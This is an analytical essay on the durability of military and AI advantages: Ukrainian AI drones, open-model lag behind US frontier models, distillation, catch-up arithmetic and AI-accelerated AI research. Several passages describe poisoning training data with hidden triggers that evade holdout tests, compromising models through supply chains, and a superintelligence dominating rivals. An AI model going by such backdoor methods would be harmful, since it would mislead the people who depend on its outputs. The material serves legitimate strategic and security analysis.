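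CSIS based its study on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting high numbers. Reports from the front are less favourable. According to Euromaidan Press' summary of a *Forbes* report (2025), developers claimed an 80 percent hit rate, but frontline commanders reported mixed results. ISW described footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet-3 locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and struck a pile of debris.

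Manufacturers disagree about how well these drones perform. ZIR told CSIS that drones using its targeting module can lock onto a target a kilometre away and hit vehicles moving at 64 kilometres an hour. Another Ukrainian manufacturer, who had tested such drones for almost two years, told an interviewer in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw", that the drones had trouble following moving targets, and that FPV cameras could not recognise a target at 500 metres. Both accounts could be accurate, since the drones and test conditions may have differed. The figure of 70 to 80 percent is probably closer to what a good system achieves in favourable conditions than to an average for the front.

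The head of the drone company Technohawk told The Moscow Times that Ukrainian fibre-optic drones hit their targets 80 percent of the time and Russian ones 25 percent, but the newspaper gave no data to support these figures.

### How a fielded AI system loses its effect

AI-enabled weapons most often lose their edge because the battlefield stops resembling their training data. In early 2022 a volunteer team, later part of Ukraine's defence ministry, trained models to recognise Russian vehicles in footage from fixed roadside cameras. When the Russians retreated from northern Ukraine, few of their vehicles still drove past such cameras, and the models lost much of their value. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at different sizes and from different angles.

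Nobody had set out to defeat those models, so this kind of loss can happen even if the enemy doesn't know the system exists. Using a model can also speed up the loss, because an enemy that sees which vehicles get hit will try new camouflage or put out inflatable decoys. Using an exploit has a similar effect, but the remedy is easier for a model, because the tank is still there under the net and developers can usually train the model to recognise it once they have enough pictures.

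Retraining can be quick. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft and missiles by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone, according to CSIS. The team then updates every listening station remotely. If Russia introduced a new type every three months, the network could not identify the latest one for about 8 percent of the time. If Russia introduced one every two weeks, that share would rise to half.

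Using the system also helps supply the new data. A drone's camera records what the enemy's equipment looks like now, and Kunertova writes that developers train their models on thousands of videos of successful strikes. But those videos leave out the vehicles whose camouflage worked, which are the examples developers most need.

An enemy can also corrupt the information a system receives. The quickest way is to interfere with its sensors, by blinding a camera or sending false navigation signals. Retraining the system may not help against this interference, and the owner may need another sensor or a different way to navigate. Repeated use of the system gives the enemy more chances to learn which tricks work.

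Poisoning the training data is slower and harder to detect. An intruder might alter the labels in a dataset so that the model learns to ignore a certain vehicle, or add a hidden trigger, such as a painted mark, that makes the model misclassify anything carrying it. Ukraine's defence ministry tests models on images that are not in the training data. This should expose a general loss of accuracy, but it would miss a hidden trigger that appears in none of the test images. Developers would have to find the poisoned examples before retraining could fix the model.

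The evidence about poisoning is much weaker than the evidence about jamming, because Kunertova drew on interviews and an expert workshop rather than battlefield measurements. The participants thought an enemy was most likely to blind surveillance sensors, flood systems with confusing data, cut undersea cables or spy on suppliers' laboratories. They considered people more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing hardware.

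The more drones a military uses, the more its enemy can capture. Even if 70 to 80 percent of 10,000 AI-enhanced drones succeeded, 2,000 to 3,000 would fail, and some of those would fall where Russian engineers could collect them. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes the onboard software much harder to reproduce. A software update may close a weakness the enemy has found, but retraining the AI can't stop the enemy from using hardware it has copied.

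Sometimes the enemy can learn how a weapon works without recovering its wreckage. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* described how the Russians intercepted a Ukrainian drone's video feed and learned from it how the drone locked onto its target and continued after losing the signal.

An enemy needs even less information to copy an idea. Anyone who sees a drone trailing a cable understands why jamming doesn't affect it. Copying removes the owner's lead even though the original still works, as happened with older battleships after 1906. More training data would not restore that lead, so the owner has to improve the weapon or produce more of it.

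### What AI adds to an old contest

The Excalibur artillery shell lost its effectiveness faster than any AI system for which good figures exist. The shell steers by satellite navigation, and its makers would not call any part of it AI. Patt (2024) told Congress in *Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt* that its hit rate in Ukraine fell from 70 percent to 6 percent after six weeks of Russian jamming. If the rate fell by the same proportion each day, it halved about every 12 days.

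Patt, a researcher at the Hudson Institute, credited these numbers to Jack Watling, a land-warfare specialist at the think tank RUSI. A US Army official later repeated them, but AFCEA's *The Need for Speed With Software Delivery* shows that the official was citing the Hudson Institute, not Army data. There is therefore less evidence for the size of the fall than its frequent repetition suggests.

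Such cycles predate computers. In 1940 German bombers found British targets at night by following radio beams. Britain discovered the first system that June and learned to jam it. In November Germany used a more precise one to guide the raid on Coventry, while British jammers were set to the wrong tone. Britain corrected the mistake and in early 1941 disrupted a third system soon after it came into use, less than a year after discovering the first.

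The table compares some of the times that Patt and CSIS report with Ukraine's effort to match Russia's fibre-optic drones.

| Change | Approximate time | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| A new weapon passes its peak effectiveness | 2 weeks | None necessarily |
| Excalibur's hit rate falls from 70 to 6 percent | 6 weeks | None |
| A radio needs reprogramming or replacement | 3 months | None |
| Zvook learns the sound of a new drone | 1 week | Central |
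| Engineers fit ZIR's targeting module to a new type of drone | Several weeks to a month | The module contains the AI, but most of the work is fitting hardware |
| Ukraine tries to match Russia's output of fibre-optic drones | More than a year, and unfinished in January 2026 | None |

Most of the losses in Ukraine would therefore have happened without AI. Jamming, capture and copying affect almost any electronic weapon, while mismatched or poisoned training data affect only systems that learn from examples. Kunertova likewise concludes that AI does not create vulnerabilities fundamentally different from existing cyber risks, though their consequences grow as forces depend more on AI.

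The simplest AI may also be the most durable. Kostiuk and colleagues found that basic computer vision works better than more complex AI for the final approach because it is fast and cheap. A tracker that follows whatever the pilot selects doesn't rely on a list of vehicle types that could go out of date. It also cannot choose a new target by itself if it loses the first one.

### Advantages that lasted longer

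Drones as a whole became more important even as individual designs kept losing their edge. Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and over 70 percent in 2025. Much of this growth came from mass production. According to the Australian Army Research Centre, Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025.

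Numbers can make up for a poor hit rate. Only about 10 percent of Ukraine's long-range attack drones reach their targets, according to a RUSI study that relied on interviews with Ukrainian officers and is described in Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. At that rate, a raid by 200 drones would still get about 20 through, and Russia has too many sites to defend them all. Plichta's *Precise mass in action*, which covers these attacks from June 2022 to January 2025, found that they imposed severe costs on Russia even though air defences could shoot the drones down.

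A larger raid may also improve each drone's chances of getting through. Russia's long-range drones became more effective in 2025. Yasir Atalan, a CSIS researcher quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn*, attributed this to drones flying higher and to launches large enough to overwhelm the defences. He did not think Ukraine's air defence had got worse. In one attack in July 2025, Russia launched 728 attack drones and decoys.

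An advantage in production lasts longer than an advantage in any particular design, but it still depends on how much the enemy can produce. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* concluded from captured hardware and intercepted messages that Russia seems to innovate more slowly than Ukraine but makes proven designs in greater numbers. For example, Ukraine experimented with fibre-optic drones first, but Russia was the first to produce them on a large scale.

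Ukraine's output also depends on money and imported parts. Its government can afford only about a third of what the country's arms industry could produce, according to Kostiuk and colleagues. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* reports that nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, compared with around 38 percent in 2025. China could still disrupt production on either side by restricting exports.

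Updating weapons quickly has also been valuable. Patt reported that drones were about 50 percent effective in Ukrainian units with their own programmers, while units that had to wait for companies to make changes struggled to reach 20 percent. If effectiveness means the share of drones that complete their missions, the first group needed about two drones for each success and the second needed about five. The units with programmers may also have had better pilots, so faster updates may not explain the whole difference. Still, a skilled team can respond to both the current countermeasure and the next one. Kostiuk and colleagues reported that Ukraine's biggest lesson was to train people early, because nobody can shorten the time training takes.

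A short-lived advantage can also have permanent results. Ukraine has disabled or destroyed about a third of Russia's pre-war Black Sea Fleet with missiles, aerial drones and explosive drone boats, most of which rely on satellite links more than on AI. Russia moved its most important ships from Crimea to the port of Novorossiysk, farther east. The sunken ships are a permanent loss, even though Russia's defences against drone boats have since improved and Novorossiysk is now a difficult target.

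## How long does a lead in AI models last?

The AI on Ukraine's drones runs on cheap chips, and either side can copy it. The most capable general-purpose models are much harder to match, because few companies have the data centres and staff to train them. The leading models, from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are closed, which means customers can send them questions but can't obtain their weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model behaves. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and trail the leaders by months.

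### Measuring a lead in months

Researchers measure a gap in months by finding the date when the leader was about as good as the follower is now. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months. This standard was lenient because an open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5 percent of repeated statistical samples. When Epoch AI required an outright higher score, the lag was six months.

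The open models were 8 index points behind on average. Epoch AI also found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the leaders needed about seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4.

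The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model it tested in April, was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own published results implied a gap of about two months. CAISI used a method borrowed from school examinations, which estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each question, so that the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

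The choice of tests explains much of that difference. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and some of those benchmarks were private. A developer can tune a model to do well on public tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

An eight-month lead can mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). If DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time.

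The gap also depends on the kind of task. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest public American models in a ranking of how well models build web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that this upset estimates that Chinese models lag by 6 to 12 months. A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They asked models to build exploits for 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The best American models became able to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

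The British testers, from the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had measured the lag in hacking ability before. Their *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, with older closed models. GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older on short tasks and one nearly seven months older on simulated network attacks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the next version, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. The tests differ too much to establish whether the gap has started to widen again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind.

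*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3 percent, a record low. That figure means little unless we know how hard the tests were. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on one set of mathematics problems, while Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On a private test of translating code between programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

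Most 2026 estimates of the gap are between four and ten months. The true gap is probably towards the upper end, because private tests give longer lags and the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released.

### How rivals catch up

Even if a company publishes no details about a new model, releasing it helps rivals by showing them that its capabilities are achievable. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. Several other companies had their own within months. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release.

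Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them as well. But the leaders also gain ideas and people, because they can read what Chinese companies publish and can offer higher salaries. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Copying also takes time. A company that understood a rival's method on the day of release might still need three months to train its own model, and the rival would keep improving during those months.

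Stealing the weights would be much faster. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a thief could copy it in about 22 hours. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online, though Meta had shared them only with approved researchers. Theft would end the developer's monopoly on the model, but the developer could still use it. The thief would need enough chips to run the model, and may not know how to build the next one.

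As costs fall, more countries can afford old capabilities. AISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a closed Anthropic model that was released five months earlier and performed about as well on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, the Anthropic model cost $12.50 a task and the DeepSeek model cost $0.28. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a good home computer matched the best models within a year.

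Some of the catching up comes from good work. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributed Z.ai's success mainly to the company's skill and long experience with such models.

### Distillation

The most disputed way of catching up is *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any accompanying reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights.

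Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek's R1 model scored 79.8 percent on a test of competition mathematics. When developers distilled R1 into smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba, a version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Distillation needs about 4 billion tokens, or fragments of text, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a company reach similar performance with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less.

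On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). CNAS, a Washington think tank, had already called the practice a national security threat in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It described distillation as part of a wider Chinese effort to overcome export controls, along with smuggling chips and renting computers abroad.

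Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also called it widely accepted in the industry. Companies commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and it is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models, so the complaint is partly about broken contracts.

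An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch AI's analysis fits the second view better. To make a model reason well in many settings, a company usually also has to train it through large-scale trial and error, and answers from Claude cannot replace that training.

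Distillation makes a closed model somewhat like an exploit that is likely to stop working once it is used. Every answer a company sells could help a rival train a competing model, so wide use can shorten the lead. The company can block suspicious accounts or reserve its best model for trusted customers, but it then loses some sales. An armed force that runs a model on a classified network doesn't expose its answers this way, but rivals may still be distilling the commercial version.

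### A catch-up calculation

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year.

Suppose that a rival has 1/*k* of the leader's computing power but adopts every improvement as soon as the leader does. It can match today's leading model once efficiency has risen *k*-fold. If efficiency grows *g*-fold a year, this takes

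*t* = ln *k* / ln *g*

years. With a quarter of the leader's computing power, the rival needs ln 4 / ln 6 = 0.77 years, or about nine months. By then the leader has made the same improvements and still has four times as much computing power, so it can train a better model. The rival needs another nine months to match that one. Each model loses its lead after nine months, but the nine-month gap remains.

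The table shows how long catching up takes under other assumptions.

| Leader's advantage in computing power | Efficiency grows 3-fold a year | 6-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 4 times | 15 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 15 months | 12 months |

Faster progress shortens the lag in months, but it doesn't reduce the leader's advantage in computing power, so a short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. According to Epoch AI, models that did not reason step by step improved by about 6 index points a year. At that pace, a seven-month lead was worth 3.5 points, compared with about 8 now.

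A rival catches up sooner if its computing power also grows. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If both sides' computing power grows at that rate, a rival with 25% of the leader's computing power needs ln 4 / (ln 6 + ln 2.5) = 0.51 years, or about six months, to match today's best model. A rival with 10% needs about ten months.

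Those ten months are close to the measured lag on private tests. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. But the match between the predicted and measured lags may be a coincidence, because other Chinese companies have different budgets and no company uses all its computing power to train one model. Distillation should also make the lag shorter than the formula predicts.

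The assumption that the rival shares every improvement is crucial. Suppose the leader keeps some methods secret, so that its efficiency rises sixfold a year and the rival's only fourfold. A fourfold advantage then grows to sixfold after one year and ninefold after two, even if the ratio of their computing power stays the same.

### What lasts longer than a model

The American lead in computing power has lasted longer than any one model's lead. Just Security, an online journal, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. Feith wrote in a Hudson Institute text that the best chips from the American company Nvidia were five to eight times as powerful as the best from China's Huawei. He thought the gap could reach 17 times by 2027 and gave export controls much of the credit.

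A stock of chips still needs constant renewal. If the world's total doubles every nine months, as quarterly sales have been doing, a country that stops buying chips will lose half its share every nine months, even though its old chips keep working. The lasting advantage is the ability to make chips or to buy them from someone who can.

Epoch AI expects that the controls and China's difficulty in expanding its own chip production will keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years. After that, the forecast is less certain. Controls give China a strong reason to develop its own chips, just as China's rare-earth embargo of 2010 led importers to look for other suppliers.

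The other resources don't all favour the United States. CNAS considers China's talent, energy and data strong enough to rival America's. Energy matters because large data centres need a great deal of electricity. Staff are a lasting resource only while they stay, but most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions do stay. Data from private customers or a war can be hard for a rival to copy, as with Ukraine's combat footage, though that footage goes out of date.

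Computing power may matter less for training a single model than outsiders had assumed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. The company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that were the best in the world at the time, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of the computing power used had typically been too high.

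If so, a rival that learned the methods might need less computing power than expected to reproduce a leading model, so keeping those methods secret is more important. Yet Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because developers use computing power to find better algorithms as well as to train models. Epoch AI found that AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments. A rival that copies existing methods may therefore still lack the computing power to discover new ones.

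Unreleased models also give a developer an advantage, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, and the developer can use the model in its own research. But withholding a model means giving up some customers, and the developer's government gains a military advantage only if its armed forces have access to the model.

### From better models to stronger forces

Armed forces use the models they have approved and installed, which may be much older than the newest ones. A country with better models can therefore lose its advantage if a rival adopts new models faster. Suppose that US models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but US forces take 18 months to put a model into service and Chinese forces take 11. Both sides will then be using models of about equal quality.

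The Pentagon has sped up access to commercial AI models for ordinary office work. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives about three million military and civilian staff access to these models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Staff can use it for unclassified work such as research and drafting documents. This may save a lot of time, but the number of people with access is poor evidence of how well a force would fight.

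US Cyber Command requested $5 million for AI in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027. Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. That averages over a hundred times Cyber Command's 2027 request each year. Cyber Command will therefore depend mostly on models that companies develop, and will have to spend its own money on training people to use them and adapting them, probably for more specialised uses.

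China may be better placed than the United States to adopt AI quickly. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress, describes a Chinese strategy of developing models openly and deploying them quickly across the economy, while the leading American companies concentrate on building the most powerful models. Adopting AI successfully in factories would not guarantee that China's army could do the same, since it has not fought a major war since 1979 and has little recent combat data of its own. There are no good public figures for how long either country takes to turn a new model into a working military system.

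For some military tasks, the newest model may add little. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable. A model that is good enough to plan deliveries of spare parts stays good enough when a rival gets a better one. Open weights also suit armed forces in one respect, because a country can run such a model on its own computers and no foreign company can withdraw it. Countries without a leading AI company can therefore use models that are only months behind the best.

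Hacking is different because defenders respond, and because a better model can increase a state's capability without new ships or aircraft. The tests of Kimi K3 showed how much a lead can matter in building a complete exploit. AISI regards the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. But owners often take longer than the lag to repair their systems, and a model can be dangerous without being the best. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

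## Does the cyber precedent carry over to AI?

Emily Goldman, who helped develop cyber persistence theory, has reached a similar view of military AI. In September 2026, Grossman and Goldman argued that armed forces racing to deploy AI are pursuing the wrong goal. They said armed forces should instead seek *analytic superiority*, an advantage in collecting data, building models and using those models in military systems, together with the ability to stop an enemy from doing the same. Other strategists think AI could end the competition by giving one country a lead its rivals can't close or a weapon they can't resist.

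### A race without a finishing line

Analytic superiority is relative, so a model that was good enough against last year's enemy may not be good enough this year. Grossman and Goldman think a force needs computing infrastructure, models, operations that use the models, and a strategy for choosing where AI would help most. A rival can get ahead in any of these or attack them. It might poison the models' training data, or plant exploits in the computers that run the models and activate the exploits when war starts.

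Their example of success is Google. In 2003 the company unveiled a system for analysing data on a scale no one had managed before, and it later added MapReduce, a method that greatly sped up its search calculations. Competitors had nothing comparable until an open-source equivalent appeared, and by then Google was using newer versions. Each advantage expired, but Google stayed ahead because it kept replacing what its rivals copied.

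Grossman and Goldman also reject *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) as a goal. The term usually means an AI system that can learn any intellectual task a human can. They say reaching AGI would be unlike building the first atomic bomb because AGI has several definitions, each with its own tests, and developers often design models to pass those tests. They consider a working model in the field always more valuable than a better one in the laboratory.

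Grossman and Goldman illustrate this with an imaginary war. One side uses the newest models to support its commanders and organise supplies for a distant conflict. The other puts small, adequate models on mobile phones and links them to gain an overwhelming analytic advantage in the first 24 hours. Grossman and Goldman leave readers to decide who would win. The scenario supports their case for deployment, but it also suggests that a one-day advantage could be decisive if its holder can win the war that day.

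Rudd told the Senate in April 2026 that advantage goes to the side that "sustains speed and efficiency" in gathering data and in building, deploying and updating models, while denying similar advantages to its adversaries. This is close to Grossman and Goldman's definition, but it is hardly independent support, because Rudd also directs the National Security Agency, where Goldman works as a strategist.

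The political scientist Michael Horowitz regards AI as a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than nuclear weapons, according to Lonergan (2025) in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. AI is not itself a weapon but improves other things, such as logistics, drones and intelligence analysis. Such technologies tend to spread slowly. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding, who found that electricity and the internet took years or decades to spread, and that a country's ability to absorb such a technology often mattered more than inventing it.

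Grossman and Goldman note that Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had already warned in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 against a fixation on AGI, but complain that the two offered no alternative concept to guide policy. The comparison with electricity is also incomplete. Electric power helped factories make many things but did little to speed up the invention of better generators. AI already helps researchers build better AI, so its development could accelerate in a way that electricity's did not.

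### The case for a decisive lead

The best-known argument for a decisive lead comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. As Wildeford summarises it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, the paper argues that the first country to build superintelligence could use this lead to create still more powerful AI and improve its cyber attack and defence, and could end up dominating the world.

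The Modern War Institute essay quotes a comparison between a country that alone has superintelligence and the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs. It describes a possible "wonder weapon" that could override cyber defences, disable enemy command systems and outwit any opponent. The comparison overstates the conquistadors' own advantage, because Cortés also had many thousands of local allies and smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population.

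Even a wonder weapon might not be an absolute weapon in Brodie's sense. American atomic bombs could still destroy Soviet cities after the Soviet Union acquired its own. But a superintelligent system that wins by outwitting an enemy's computers and commanders would provide an enormous relative advantage, much of which could disappear once the enemy has an equally good system. The exception would be an AI that designed a new weapon against which no defence worked, since that weapon would stay useful after the enemy caught up.

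Sutton made a more modest claim to Congress in April 2026, that "first movers who rapidly adopt AI" would gain advantages over fast followers. She did not estimate how large those advantages would be or how long they would last. Her claim concerns adoption as well as invention, so it is compatible with Rudd's emphasis on keeping up the pace. In a counterexample from outside AI, Ukraine tried fibre-optic drones first, but Russia gained more from them.

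The political scientist Alex Weisiger accepts that AGI would bring real military advantages but thinks people exaggerate them. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, and that even a perfect intelligence will often lose to an unpredictable opponent.

Being smarter does not always help an attacker. Suppose an attacker can cross the mountains by one of two passes, and the defender can guard only one. The attack succeeds 10 percent of the time at the guarded pass and 90 percent at the other. If the defender chooses by secretly tossing a coin, the attacker succeeds (10 + 90)/2 = 50 percent of the time, however clever it is. AI could still improve the odds in other ways. Better drones might raise the success rate at the guarded pass to 50 percent, which would bring the average to 70 percent. If AI-assisted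 spying revealed which pass was guarded, the attacker could take the other and succeed 90 percent of the time.

Weisiger's historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. The German plan depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come, and if French and British generals had understood it sooner, they could have cut off the advancing army. AGI might have identified this plan as Germany's best option, but the plan would still have been a gamble.

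Weisiger thinks an AI would be most likely to outperform people in cyber operations, but he doubts it could leave an enemy defenceless even there. Many critical systems have an *air gap*, meaning they are not connected to outside networks, and he says an AI has no reliable way across. But Stuxnet reached the machines at Natanz on memory sticks, so an air gap can delay an attack and make its success uncertain, but it is not a complete defence. An AI would need people, or equipment tampered with in advance, to carry its code across.

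### No patch for a general ability

A patch disables an exploit, but an AI model that found the flaw can still search for others. The model therefore resembles the team that writes exploits, which is the more lasting part of a cyber force.

A rival can still reduce the ability's value. If both countries use models of similar quality to scan the same software, the defender may fix most of the flaws before the attacker can use them. The attacker's model works as well as before but finds fewer targets. This loss depends on the rival's progress, as it did for the older battleships after 1906, and the attacker can recover by improving its model faster than the rival does.

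A general model may also have weaknesses. Weisiger points out that current AI combines impressive problem-solving with unexpected basic mistakes, and expects enemies to look for blind spots in any military AGI. Sutton warned Congress that attackers can compromise AI models anywhere in their supply chains, from the training data to the finished system. If an army runs the same model in ten thousand drones, a trick that fools one of them may fool them all. In this respect, a blind spot is as dangerous to a model's owner as a patch is to an exploit's owner, except that the model's owner can often retrain it.

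Cyber exploits and AI models also differ in what a state risks by using them. A state may lose an exploit by using it, which is why waiting is sometimes the best choice in Axelrod and Iliev's timing model. Using an AI model may help rivals copy it, but the state's own copy keeps working, so the state has less reason to save the model for a crisis. It has more reason to hide particular uses, since an enemy that learns how an AI chooses targets can start preparing decoys.

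### Leads that might compound

If AI speeds up AI research, the company or country with the best models may improve faster than its rivals and extend its lead. Owning one zero-day exploit, by contrast, does little to help a state find the next.

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for more than eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI.

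METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the published calculation, scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capabilities index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

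METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to.

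Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies that AI has sped up researchers by much more. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.) Capabilities grow because companies use more computing power and find better algorithms. If each used to supply half of the growth, and growth in computing power has not sped up, algorithms must now supply three times as much as before to double the total (0.5 + 1.5 = 2).

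Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra used a simple formula in which the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With the same computing power, tripling the pace requires nine times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimated that labour would need to increase four to nine times, then raised the estimate to roughly ten because the easiest discoveries are made first. Anthropic staff had informally estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The two figures are surprisingly close, but the first depends heavily on the formula and the second on people's impressions of their own work.

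Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and it allowed a colleague with no conflict of interest to review the work of a team member who had declined a job offer from Anthropic.

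In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's August report that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy sets a further threshold for when AI makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. On 10 November, the company said it had met this threshold, based more on what it expected from future models than on what it had observed.

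For a military contest, the greatest limitation is that METR measured how fast Anthropic's models improved, not how far ahead of other developers' models they were. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. The difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

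How a speedup affects the lead depends on whether the rival speeds up too. The table shows the position after a year if the leader starts seven months ahead, measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| Leader's pace | Rival's pace | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | How long ago the leader was where the rival is now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | Old pace | 7 | 7 months |
| 2 times | 2 times | 7 | 3.5 months |
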